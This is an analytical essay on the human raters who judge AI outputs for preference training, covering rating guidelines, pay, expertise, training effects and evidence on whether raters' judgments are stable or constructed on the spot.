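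The prompts came from real conversations between people and chatbots. For each prompt, two different AI models wrote an answer, about 1,700 characters long on average. A rater then worked through these steps:

1. She decided whether to rate the pair at all. She skipped requests for medical or legal advice, for example, and any task that required her to understand code, unless she belonged to the programming group.
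2. She scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and explained each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words.
3. She marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marked both as invalid, and justified this in 10 to 50 words.

She could search the web to check facts, but she couldn't use AI tools.

The guidelines left raters little room for personal taste. Raters had to prioritize overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, and could use length or complexity only to break a tie. In one worked example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that names England but gets the date and city right, because the user asked about the winner. Raters who thought two answers were equally good still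 had to choose, and were supposed to slightly prefer the shorter one. They also had to avoid phrases such as "I think that" in their explanations.

Three to five people rated each pair independently. Wang and colleagues averaged the three ratings closest to one another, or discarded the pair if even those were far apart. They didn't train reward models on pairs whose average rounded to zero. If three raters can't choose between two answers and all follow the rule about ties, their ratings will match those of three people who mildly prefer short answers, and the reward model will learn from them in the same way.

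The published procedure doesn't include telling raters how others judged the same pair, or how a model trained on their ratings behaves. Raters may learn what a reviewer thought of their work, since Translated lets them appeal bad reviews. Scale AI bases pay on the project, the skills it requires and the local cost of living, while Translated pays raters at least their local minimum wage.

The time a rating takes varies widely. Raters in *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), who judged feedback on fiction, spent a median of 82 seconds on each item. Raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took about seven minutes just to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) paid people on the crowdwork site Prolific an estimated $18 an hour. At that rate, a rater earns about 41 cents for 82 seconds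 and $2.10 for seven minutes, regardless of the rating they give.

### Which do I like, which is correct, and which fits the guidelines?

A rater who marks one answer as better may be reporting which answer she likes, which she thinks is correct, or which she thinks fits the guidelines, and only the first of these is clearly a preference.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, 20 everyday prompts each with four answers per prompt, and asked which answer they preferred. People can disagree on such questions without either being mistaken. For example, one person who writes to a chatbot about a loss may want a reply in religious terms, and another may not. But people can choose only from the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 AI models tended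 to express similar values, so if models write all the options, the answer a person would like best may never appear.

A question about correctness is different because the rater can be wrong. If she ranks the England answer higher because she misremembers the final, someone can correct her by showing her the result, but any improvement in her later answers would not be evidence that she had discovered a preference.

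Raters who judge whether an output fits the guidelines are applying someone else's standards. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this role "extension", because the rater extends the designers' judgments to cases they have no time to consider. If the designers think a rater got a case wrong, they have no reason not to overrule her. Raters may instead supply evidence, about a fact or about what their community believes, or have authority, so that their choice gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. Coyne thinks raters could have such authority only as a representative group, and probably only if the developer consents to it.

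The distinction affects how a developer should check ratings. Comparing them with the designers' own labels makes sense for extension but not for authority, where raters are meant to be free to disagree with the designers. Agreement between raters is a reasonable check on factual judgments, but people reporting their own tastes have no reason to agree.

A single rating often reflects several criteria. Wang and colleagues counted keywords in their raters' explanations and found that 49 percent mentioned correctness, 50 percent clarity or format, and 31 percent length. Some raters may also consider what the AI ought to learn. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments because they believed they were training a system.

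Researchers can separate these questions by asking for one thing at a time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose the answer they would prefer to receive. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters were told to ignore correctness and judge which answer to a programming request better suited a person described to them. Those instructions removed the question of fact, but the raters were guessing what someone else would like rather than reporting their own preferences.

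Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could rate consistently and still disagree with the others, even if none of them had constructed a preference or changed her mind.

### Four groups of raters

The people who judge AI outputs include crowd workers, contracted domain experts, everyday users who give feedback on answers to their own requests, and voters on public comparison sites. On these sites, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The best known of these sites began as Chatbot Arena.

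| | Practice at rating | Familiarity | Stakes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Often a lot | Everyday subjects, few specialist ones | Pay and further work | Sometimes, on whether they agree with experts |
| Contracted experts | Less, but much practice in their job | High within their field | Pay, or professional interest | Seldom on whether the work would have succeeded |
| Everyday users | Occasional | They know what they wanted, if not always the subject | The answer matters to them, but the rating hardly does | Sometimes on whether the answer worked, usually after rating it |
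| Voters on comparison sites | Varies widely | They choose the subject | Usually little | Which models wrote the answers |

Crowd workers can get a lot of practice. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, three people each judged 3,973 pairs of a user characteristic and a prompt, deciding whether the characteristic was relevant to the prompt. But the researchers had chosen these people through a pilot study, partly because their answers were consistent. If such raters are consistent later, the reason may be how they were selected rather than how much they practiced. List's early studies of card traders had a similar selection problem.

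Contracted experts know far more about what they judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. People from the same occupation compared the finished pieces without being told whether a person or an AI had made them, and gave detailed reasons for their rankings. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders may sometimes have guessed, because the models had recognizable habits, such as the frequent em dashes of OpenAI's models.

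An expert's hour of attention is far more than a crowd worker's 82 seconds, but it doesn't meet every condition in Plott's hypothesis. An accountant who prefers one of two spreadsheets doesn't then use it with a client and find out what was wrong with it. She has had such feedback in her own job, perhaps for years, and may apply what she learned. The stakes also differ from those in her job, where a bad spreadsheet could lose her the client.

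Money may not be an expert's main reason for taking part. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 judgments of legal work from practicing lawyers for *JudgmentBench*. The researchers value the lawyers' time at about $48,500, but much of it was unpaid. The lawyers may have cared about doing the job well, although none of them would have to rely on the documents in court.

Some expert evaluations don't ask experts to choose between answers. HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models answer clinicians' questions, has 525 cases. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the test's scores come from criteria that physicians developed separately for each case. The physicians therefore decide what a good answer should contain, which is mostly a matter of fact and professional standards, rather than which of two answers they like.

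Everyday users have an advantage over hired raters because they asked for the answer and know what they wanted it for. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe will eat the result. But she may click thumbs-up before she starts cooking, and she gains nothing by clicking. If the chatbot offers two recipes and she cooks the one she picks, her choice has a consequence, though she still won't learn how the other would have turned out. She may also like an answer because it agrees with her. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

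A voter on a comparison site also writes her own prompt, but she may have no use for the answer. She might type a riddle just to see which model solves it. Learning afterward which company's model she voted for doesn't show her whether she chose well.

### Whether raters construct their judgments

Slovic expects people to construct preferences when options are complex and perhaps unfamiliar, as they often are in rating. Each pair of answers is new to the rater. One may be thorough and the other easy to read, and she has to decide on the spot how much thoroughness matters. Hired raters don't have to live with the choice and rarely learn whether it was a good one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even trained raters repeatedly met pairs too ambiguous or subjective to choose between with confidence.

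The form of the question also affects ratings. Yang and colleagues had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 tasks. Lawyers from the same group either compared two documents or scored one against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The ranking from the comparisons closely matched the intended order, with an average correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking from the rubric scores barely matched it (0.15), although scoring took more than twice as long.

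As with choosing and pricing bets, the two kinds of question may have drawn attention to different features. But the result is weak evidence that the lawyers constructed their preferences when asked, because they could award points only for what was on the list. They might have had a settled view of which document was best but been unable to express it in the scores.

Working conditions could also affect ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained stress may change what raters reward, for example by making them favor warmer or more reassuring answers. If many raters work under the same strain, their judgments could shift together, and averaging wouldn't remove the shift. There are no data on this hypothesis yet, and it is hard to test because published rating datasets seldom record workload, breaks or what else a rater had read that day.

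There is also a good case that most ratings are not constructed in any troubling sense, because people can know a kind of item well without having seen the particular one they are rating. List's experienced traders readily swapped the mugs and chocolate bars he gave them, though they had never seen those particular items. Most raters have likewise been reading explanations and letters all their lives. They may never have seen these two explanations of compound interest, but they may already know well that they like worked examples and dislike being talked down to.

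Many pairs also have a clear winner. If one answer ignores the question, a rater doesn't need to decide how much she values thoroughness. Even Ghafouri and colleagues make an exception for such pairs. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that experts can share a standard even when their individual judgments are unreliable. The lawyers' individual comparisons favored the document of higher intended quality only 67 percent of the time, but combining them ranked the documents in nearly the intended order. If each lawyer had invented a standard on the spot, the errors would have been less likely to cancel out.

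Guidelines could make construction less important by fixing the trade-offs in advance. A rater who is told to put correctness before clarity doesn't have to decide which matters more to her. However, Wang and colleagues' order of priorities begins with overall helpfulness, a score that takes account of all the other qualities. To give that score, the rater still has to weigh correctness against clarity, only at an earlier step.

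The argument that raters construct their preferences when asked is therefore strongest for pairs of outputs that are close in overall merit, where the rater has to trade one good quality against another and no fact or rule settles which output is better. How much this affects a set of ratings depends on how many such pairs it contains.

### What automatic checks leave to raters

Developers can now train models on many problems without a rater. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and reward the model accordingly. Wang and colleagues note that developers who use such rewards still rely on human feedback where a program can't easily check the answer. Their example is an engaging story, which a reader might judge by its creativity, pace or plot.

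Using programs to check answers changes the mix of comparisons that raters see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 100 comparisons have an answer that a program can check, 30 have a clear winner, and 20 are close calls for which raters construct a preference on the spot. If programs take over the first 50, the share of raters' judgments that are constructed rises from 20 to 40 percent, although no rater has become less consistent. The share could rise further as models improve, because two good answers are less likely to have a clear winner than a good one and a bad one.

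Sometimes a program can check only part of a task. *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, a test with 670 checkpoints in which AI agents handle 100 cases using electronic health records. A program checks whether the agent has left the record in the right state, while graders use rubrics to assess its reasoning and documentation. Raters still have to judge some questions of fact when automatic checks are used, as the many mentions of correctness in the NVIDIA data show.

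#### When the output is beyond the rater

A person who can't program can't tell by reading which of two programs works. Wang and colleagues had general raters skip such tasks and recruited raters with software engineering experience for programming, and with relevant degrees for science and mathematics. Even experts need time, though. In GDPval, an expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, while a professional took 404 minutes to do the work. By 2025, graders considered 47.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the human expert's. As a model outperforms more people, it will become harder to find people who can catch its mistakes.

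A rater who can't tell which answer is correct still has to choose one. She may go by a confident tone, a tidy layout or length. Yang and colleagues warn that raters can agree often because they rely on the same surface cues. Her judgment is then constructed in one sense, since she has built it from whatever she noticed. But if the question is which program works, there is a right answer, and to find it she needs to see what happens when the programs run rather than reflect on her preferences.

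A rubric written by someone who understands the subject can also help by telling the rater what to look for. But it helps only as far as its criteria cover what matters, and the lawyers' scores suggest that even experts find it hard to list what matters.

### What training teaches raters

Many raters get feedback before they start, even if they get none afterward. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a common procedure in which new raters label a few documents that already have approved answers. If the results aren't good enough, the project retrains the raters or, preferably, clarifies the guidelines. *Thomson* (2026) recommends a round in which raters judge the same difficult items separately, then settle their differences as a group and update the guidelines before the main work begins.

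In *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, every rater had to complete a phase in which they received individual reports on their errors and discussed them in groups. Only raters who agreed enough with experts' labels could continue.

This is the kind of practice with feedback that Plott's hypothesis requires, and it has a real stake, since a rater who fails loses the work. But the feedback is about what the experts think. A trainee who learns that she scored an answer too low can move towards the expert's score, whatever she thought of the answer before, as sellers in repeated auctions move towards the market price. Her later consistency would then come from shaping, and consistency among the remaining raters would also come partly from selection, because the people who didn't move have left.

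#### An experiment with a delivery game

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether training changes the preferences people state. Their participants learned a simple computer game in which a vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin it collects and gains 50 when it reaches its destination. They then saw pairs of short routes and said which route in each pair they preferred.

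In an invented example, one route detours to collect a coin in three moves, for a total of −3 + 1 = −2, while another makes three moves straight towards the destination, for a total of −3. The first has the higher score so far, but the second is better play because it ends closer to the 50 points. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of ten. One group learned to add up the points, one learned to judge how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and one had no such training. Each person judged 50 pairs of routes. Both kinds of training moved people's answers significantly towards the rule they had learned. In further experiments, changing only the wording of the question sometimes had a similar effect.

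All the participants had learned the same point values, so the training changed how they answered but not what counted as success. It didn't always make their answers more useful for teaching an AI to play, and the answers from people who had learned to add up points led to comparatively poor results. These people also applied their rule in a second game, but those who had learned to compare routes with the best play didn't carry theirs over, perhaps because the harder rule had tired them.

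This shows that training can shape ratings, but not whether it also changes tastes, because the researchers assigned the points and the participants had no existing tastes about them to change. To find out, researchers would have to adapt Tufano's test. They could train one group of raters to favor brief answers and another to favor detailed ones, then let both groups choose answers to their own questions, for their own use. If the groups still differed, the training would have affected what people want and not only how they rate.

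Contractors may influence how strongly their raters judge. In the NVIDIA data, Scale AI's raters mostly marked one answer as clearly better, while Translated's more often called the difference slight. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may train its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. But Translated's raters worked in other languages and probably on easier prompts, so the answers they compared may have differed less.

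Whether shaping is a problem depends on what the developer wants to know. If raters are supposed to apply the guidelines, shaping is the purpose of the training. If they are judging facts and the experts' labels are right, moving towards those labels makes the ratings more accurate. But if the developer wants to know which answers people like, the same procedure makes the ratings less useful. A rater who preferred warmer or shorter answers than the experts did could learn to hide this preference, or fail the qualifying test and never appear in the data.

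## How stable raters' judgments of AI outputs are

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 75 of them pick A. This could mean that 75 people firmly prefer A and 25 firmly prefer B, or that all 100 lean towards A and each would pick it three times out of four. If each person rates the pair only once, the data look the same in both cases. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), reward modeling usually assumes that one rater's label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. A reward model built on that assumption would learn the same thing from both groups.

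To tell the groups apart, someone has to ask the same people again. The firm raters would all repeat their answers. A rater who picks A with a steady probability of 0.75 gives the same answer twice with probability

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

Suppose a rater compares the same two AI outputs, A and B, twice, and each time independently has a 0.75 probability of picking A. She will contradict herself 37.5 percent of the time, although her preference never changes. If her probability of picking A were 0.6, she would repeat her choice 52 percent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from tossing a coin.

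An answer that changes with something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question or the order of the options, is better evidence of preference construction than disagreement between raters or some switching by one rater. Disagreement is not evidence that any one rater's judgments are unstable, and a rater with a stable but weak preference can still switch answers sometimes.

In practice, raters can also disagree with one another while each stays mostly consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were in form, in meaning and overall. They agreed with one another more about form than about meaning or overall similarity. But when they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, they gave exactly the same score for meaning 19 times out of 24, compared with 18 for form and 16 for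 overall similarity. These are judgments of similarity, not preferences, and 24 repeats are very few.

### The same comparison three days later

The most direct evidence on preferences comes from a small part of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Participants compared two answers to requests they had once made to ChatGPT. The model wrote one answer with notes about the person's life and the other without them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

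A repeat rate of 68 percent could have very different explanations. The raters might have had a steady preference in every comparison and picked their favorite 80 percent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they might have had a firm preference in 36 percent of the comparisons and chosen at random in the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. Some of the changes may also have been small, because raters could answer "about the same", and moving to that from "slightly better" counted as a change.

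These people knew what they had asked for and why, which is more than most hired raters know. The researchers had also used an AI model to select pairs that differed substantially. A repeat rate of 68 percent is not very high under those conditions, but we can't tell how much familiarity helped because no strangers judged the same pairs.

Because the slight preferences were so inconsistent, the researchers tested their reward model only on the strong ones. This gave them a clearer target but left out the close comparisons, where raters are most likely to construct their preferences.

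### Similar items with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in data that other researchers had collected. They took the idea of a non-attitude from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later survey researchers suggested that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

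Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for one of the datasets, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Most of these people talked to AI models about subjects of their choice and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines about what made an answer good. For the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. They designed it to study disagreement between people, so they included many borderline requests. Its raters judged requests, not outputs, so it is only indirect evidence about ratings of AI answers.

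Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, about one standard deviation of the differences.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people scored | Answers to their own prompts | Harmfulness of requests |
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
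| Scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |

Both percentages include differences that a perfectly stable rater could produce. The two prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but the answers were also identical in only 65. In the other 71, the answers differed at least slightly, and one may have been better.

An appendix reports a wider count of nearly 44,000 PRISM pairs, of which 55 percent were inconsistent. The rate is about the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, which suggests that it may mostly reflect differences between the answers rather than how people respond to near-repetitions.

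The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, because it counts some expected differences in scores as inconsistent. In 392 of the 673 pairs of scores, Ghafouri and colleagues expected the two requests to get different scores. For example, they expected people to give a higher score to a request for a more graphic story about children tormenting a cat. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater had scored the request the researchers considered worse more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. Their more careful classification counts 78 of the 673 cases, or 11.6 percent, as strongly inconsistent. In 47 of these, a rater gave very different scores to requests that meant the same thing. In the other 31, the rater scored the milder request more than 15 points higher than the worse one.

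### Identical answers in PRISM

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They sorted the cases into four groups:

- They called 25 cases (57 percent) non-attitudes. One person typed "Hello", got a friendly greeting in return, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
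- They called 14 cases (32 percent) constructed preferences. Someone who asked whether Kanye West is a good role model rated the same noncommittal answer 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may have depended on which of these the rater had in mind.
- They put 4 cases (9 percent) down to problems with the measurement. A model had merely repeated one person's question, and that person rated the result 47 and 1.
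- They called the last case a real but unsettled view, about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among raters. The 44 cases are in the sample because their scores differed, and the paper doesn't report how many identical answers got similar scores, so we can't work out how often raters were consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues also assigned the categories themselves, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. This result follows largely from their view that nobody has preferences about greetings, though they see it as a sign that the categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable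 constructed preference could produce the same scores.

#### What else was on the screen

The way PRISM collected its scores suggests other explanations. When a person started a conversation, up to four models answered, and the person rated all the answers on one screen. The highest-rated model then gave two answers to each later message, side by side. These were usually similar, and for a simple message like "Thank you" they could well be the same. In some of the 44 pairs, the person may therefore have rated both answers on one screen, within seconds of each other. A large gap between those scores would then be weak evidence about stability over time. The rater may have thought she was supposed to pick a winner, or rated one answer and ignored the other.

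A slider that nobody moves records a score of 50, and Kirk and colleagues found a spike in the scores there. Ghafouri and colleagues describe nine of their PRISM cases in detail, and four include a score of exactly 50. The person who rated a greeting 10, 50 and 100 may not have chosen the 50, but the 10 and the 100 are still hard to reconcile.

Scores may also depend on the neighboring answers. A plain answer might get 85 next to three poor ones and 55 next to three excellent ones. Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers from raters so that scores in one conversation would not influence scores in the next, but this doesn't stop people from comparing answers on the same screen. Ghafouri and colleagues matched cases by prompt, answer and model, but not by the other answers shown. If neighbors do matter, the effect would resemble what happened with the card dealers, who valued a set of thirteen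 cards below a set of ten when they saw only one of the sets. Scoring an answer relative to its neighbors could also be a sensible way to use a scale with no fixed meaning.

#### General principles and particular ratings

Before their conversations, PRISM participants also said how important it was to them that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. After each conversation, they said how much these qualities had influenced their choice of the best answer. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two, so someone who said that safety mattered a great deal to her did not necessarily say later that it had influenced her choice.

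We would expect this if people build their judgments from whatever they notice in the answers. But Kirk and colleagues point out that a person who cares about safety may have talked about recipes, where safety hardly came up, or may have found none of the answers safe. A fairer test would compare people's principles with their choices in conversations where those principles clearly applied.

### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

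Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs of PluriHarms requests differed only in wording. If raters respond to the meaning of a request, they should give both requests in a pair about the same score.

| Subject of the pair (raters) | Average scores | Within 15 points | More than 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives (100) | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89.0% | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app (90) | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63.3% | 22.2% |
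| Overriding a reactor's safety systems (91) | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58.2% | 24.2% |
| All three (281) | | 70.8% | 16.7% |

The most extreme rater scored one of the two reactor requests 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that people construct their judgments from surface features, such as a word that sounds alarming.

It is debatable whether the requests are equivalent, since one researcher decided which ones were. Li and colleagues had also used an AI model to write eleven versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and could keep up to two of them. If the two reactor requests are versions of the same original, they were meant to differ in harmfulness. Raters as a group scored one of them 15 points higher, and may have been reacting to its wording or to a real difference.

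The app requests are better evidence that individual judgments vary, because the average scores were almost the same but more than a fifth of raters gave scores over 30 points apart. This doesn't show that the wording caused the variation, because nobody in PluriHarms scored exactly the same request twice. If 20 percent of raters would have differed by that much on an identical request, the change in wording would explain almost none of these differences.

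Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who scored two pairs of reworded requests. The average scores shifted significantly for one pair but not the other. Two people gave scores at least 15 points apart.

The pattern across the three pairs is consistent with familiarity making people's judgments steadier, since few people know much about reactors and nearly everyone understands a question about where an executive went to college. But the college question is also obviously harmless, so most people will rate it close to zero both times, whatever they know about banking.

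### What changes when inconsistent raters are dropped

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. This result relies on a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variance of random sets of the same person's scores:

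inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance of a random set.

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary about as much within one theme as they do overall, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most people's average ratio was below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters.

However, a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a person's judgments are unstable. Suppose someone gives five requests about self-harm scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the requests range from a question about prevention to a request for instructions. If her other scores are equally spread out, her ratio is about 1, even if she would give the same five scores next week. Someone who gives all five a 90 without reading past the topic has a ratio of 0. Since Li and colleagues chose requests that cover the full range of harm, a careful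 reader should give varied scores within many themes.

People with low ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, from which Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments bias the results towards leniency. But people with low ratios may be strict about whole topics, while others decide case by case.

The 18.6 percent figure also seems to combine two comparisons. In simulations with panels of five raters, the verdicts on 17 of the 150 requests flipped when the panels included only people with low ratios, and 11 flipped when they included only people with high ratios. The total of 28 is close to 18.6 percent of the requests, while 17 is about 11 percent. Dropping half the raters at random would probably change some verdicts too, because so many of the requests are borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering raters this way would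 improve a reward model.

#### Who is inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues found that none of the traits they tested, including age, education, income, politics and social media use, usefully predicted a person's inconsistency ratio in PluriHarms, so developers could not use these traits to screen out unstable raters. In their statistical model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in the ratio, and differences between people for only about a tenth. Theme may matter more partly because requests differ more in harmfulness within some themes than within others.

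Ghafouri and colleagues did not test familiarity with AI separately. Li and colleagues had given raters a short questionnaire about their knowledge of AI, but the answers were combined with measures of empathy, imagination and moral concern into one broad factor. That factor didn't predict inconsistency, but it could have hidden an effect of AI knowledge. The PRISM survey asked people directly how familiar they were with AI language models, and 28 percent said very familiar, 61 percent somewhat and 10 percent not at all. Ghafouri and colleagues report that traits didn't predict inconsistency in PRISM either, but they give detailed results only for PluriHarms.

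### Inattention and other objections

Many of these results might reflect careless raters. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear cases, and that they vary with the content and wording of the item. This rules out a few people clicking at random throughout, but usually careful people may still have had lapses, which would also depend on content if people pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about abortion. If raters have clear views but don't bother to express them, the remedy is a better interface or shorter shifts rather than help forming preferences.

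Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that statistical models for noisy ratings exist, such as those that estimate how reliable each rater is, but they argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information and should be left out, while a constructed preference contains some information about what a person values, provided that researchers take account of how they asked. A model that treats both as random noise loses this distinction. In practice, though, the distinction is hard to draw from two scores, as the 44 PRISM cases show.

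They also answer the objection that consistency checks cost too much. They suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent would add $250 to the $5,000 budget.

This would give a good estimate for the project as a whole, but not for each rater. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. With 20 repeated comparisons, someone whose true repeat rate is 62.5 percent could easily score anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent. A developer who dropped everyone near 50 percent would lose many people with steady but weak preferences. To tell these people from raters with no steady preference, the developer would have to repeat each comparison several times, or change an irrelevant cue and see whether the answers follow it.

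### Raters under strain

To show how stress among raters could bias a reward model, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk start from the Bradley–Terry formula but let the score of an answer depend on the rater's state, *s*. The probability that she prefers answer A to answer B is then

p_s = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A(s) − r_B(s))),

and the reward model learns from the average of p_s over all the states raters were in.

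Suppose, with invented numbers, that rested raters choose a warm answer over a plain one 50 percent of the time, and strained raters choose it 80 percent of the time. If strained raters supply 40 percent of the ratings, the warm answer wins

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62 percent

of comparisons. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions only makes the estimate of 62 percent more precise. If moods varied from person to person and pushed judgments in different directions, more ratings would help. Measures of agreement wouldn't reveal the problem, because raters who work under the same strain may agree with one another.

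Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list five predictions and say how large an effect would count as support, but they don't test the idea. They plan a pilot study that would look for signs of the bias in publicly available models, such as answers that offer strong emotional reassurance very early. A model could have that style for many other reasons, and they say they draw no conclusions about how any particular model was trained. They also note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from people who compare answers. A more direct test would give the same raters identical comparisons at the beginning and end of a long shift and vary what they read in between.

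### A month of conversations with the same AI

PRISM, PluriHarms and the memory study relied on whatever experience raters already had. Giving people the experience is a better way to test whether it changes their judgments. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a version of Llama-3.1-70B adjusted to act more or less eager for a relationship. The friendliest versions joked, expressed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coolest were formal and distant. People rated the AI after every conversation.

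After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cool ones had risen by 0.19. The researchers conclude that the brief encounters developers usually rely on lead them to overestimate how much people will like friendly behavior in the long run.

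By contrast, people found the friendly and cool versions about equally helpful throughout the month. So practice at rating, or boredom with the study, didn't change every comparison in the same way. Perhaps people can tell quickly whether an answer is useful but need longer to find out whether they enjoy someone's company. But helpfulness ratings did shift with the topic. People randomly assigned to discuss personal matters found the AI less and less helpful compared with those assigned to discuss government policy.

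A natural explanation for the change in engagingness, based on Plott's hypothesis, is that repeated experience corrected a misleading first impression. But people may instead have grown tired of a style they did enjoy at first, as they can tire of a song. In that case, their taste changed, and both the first and last ratings were correct when they gave them.

Other measures make it even harder to say what people had discovered. Those with friendly versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster over the month than the others' did. The advantage of the friendly versions therefore shrinks with experience if a developer asks which AI people find engaging, but grows if the developer asks which one they would miss.

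The experiment is strong evidence that average judgments can shift with exposure, but it doesn't measure how consistent individuals are. Each conversation was new, so nobody rated the same answer twice. A person's scores could have varied widely from day to day while the average changed smoothly. People gained experience of the AI and practice at rating it at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

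### Expertise, training and pay

The evidence about expertise, training and pay is less direct. Researchers could test whether expertise makes judgments more stable by giving engineers and members of the public the same reactor requests twice, once in the original wording and once reworded. If rewording changed the engineers' scores less, their knowledge would be a likely reason, although engineers differ from other people in many ways. The legal experts whose comparisons ranked documents in nearly the intended order were consistent as a group, but individual lawyers might still have given different answers a week later.

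The effects of practice would be easier to study because data already exist. Each PluriHarms rater scored 150 requests, so researchers could check whether similar requests got more similar scores later in the task. Training, unlike practice, can make raters more consistent just by giving them a rule, such as adding up the points in the delivery game.

PRISM paid people £9 an hour and the memory study paid them $14, regardless of their answers. Camerer and Hogarth's review of other tasks suggests that performance pay might make ratings less scattered without making people less sensitive to irrelevant cues.

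It is also hard to decide what to pay raters for. A developer can reward accuracy when a question has a correct answer, but not when it asks which answer a rater likes. Rewarding her for repeating her earlier choices gives her a reason to memorize them, and rewarding her for agreeing with other raters gives her a reason to guess what they will say. Her ratings could then become very stable without the developer learning what she likes.
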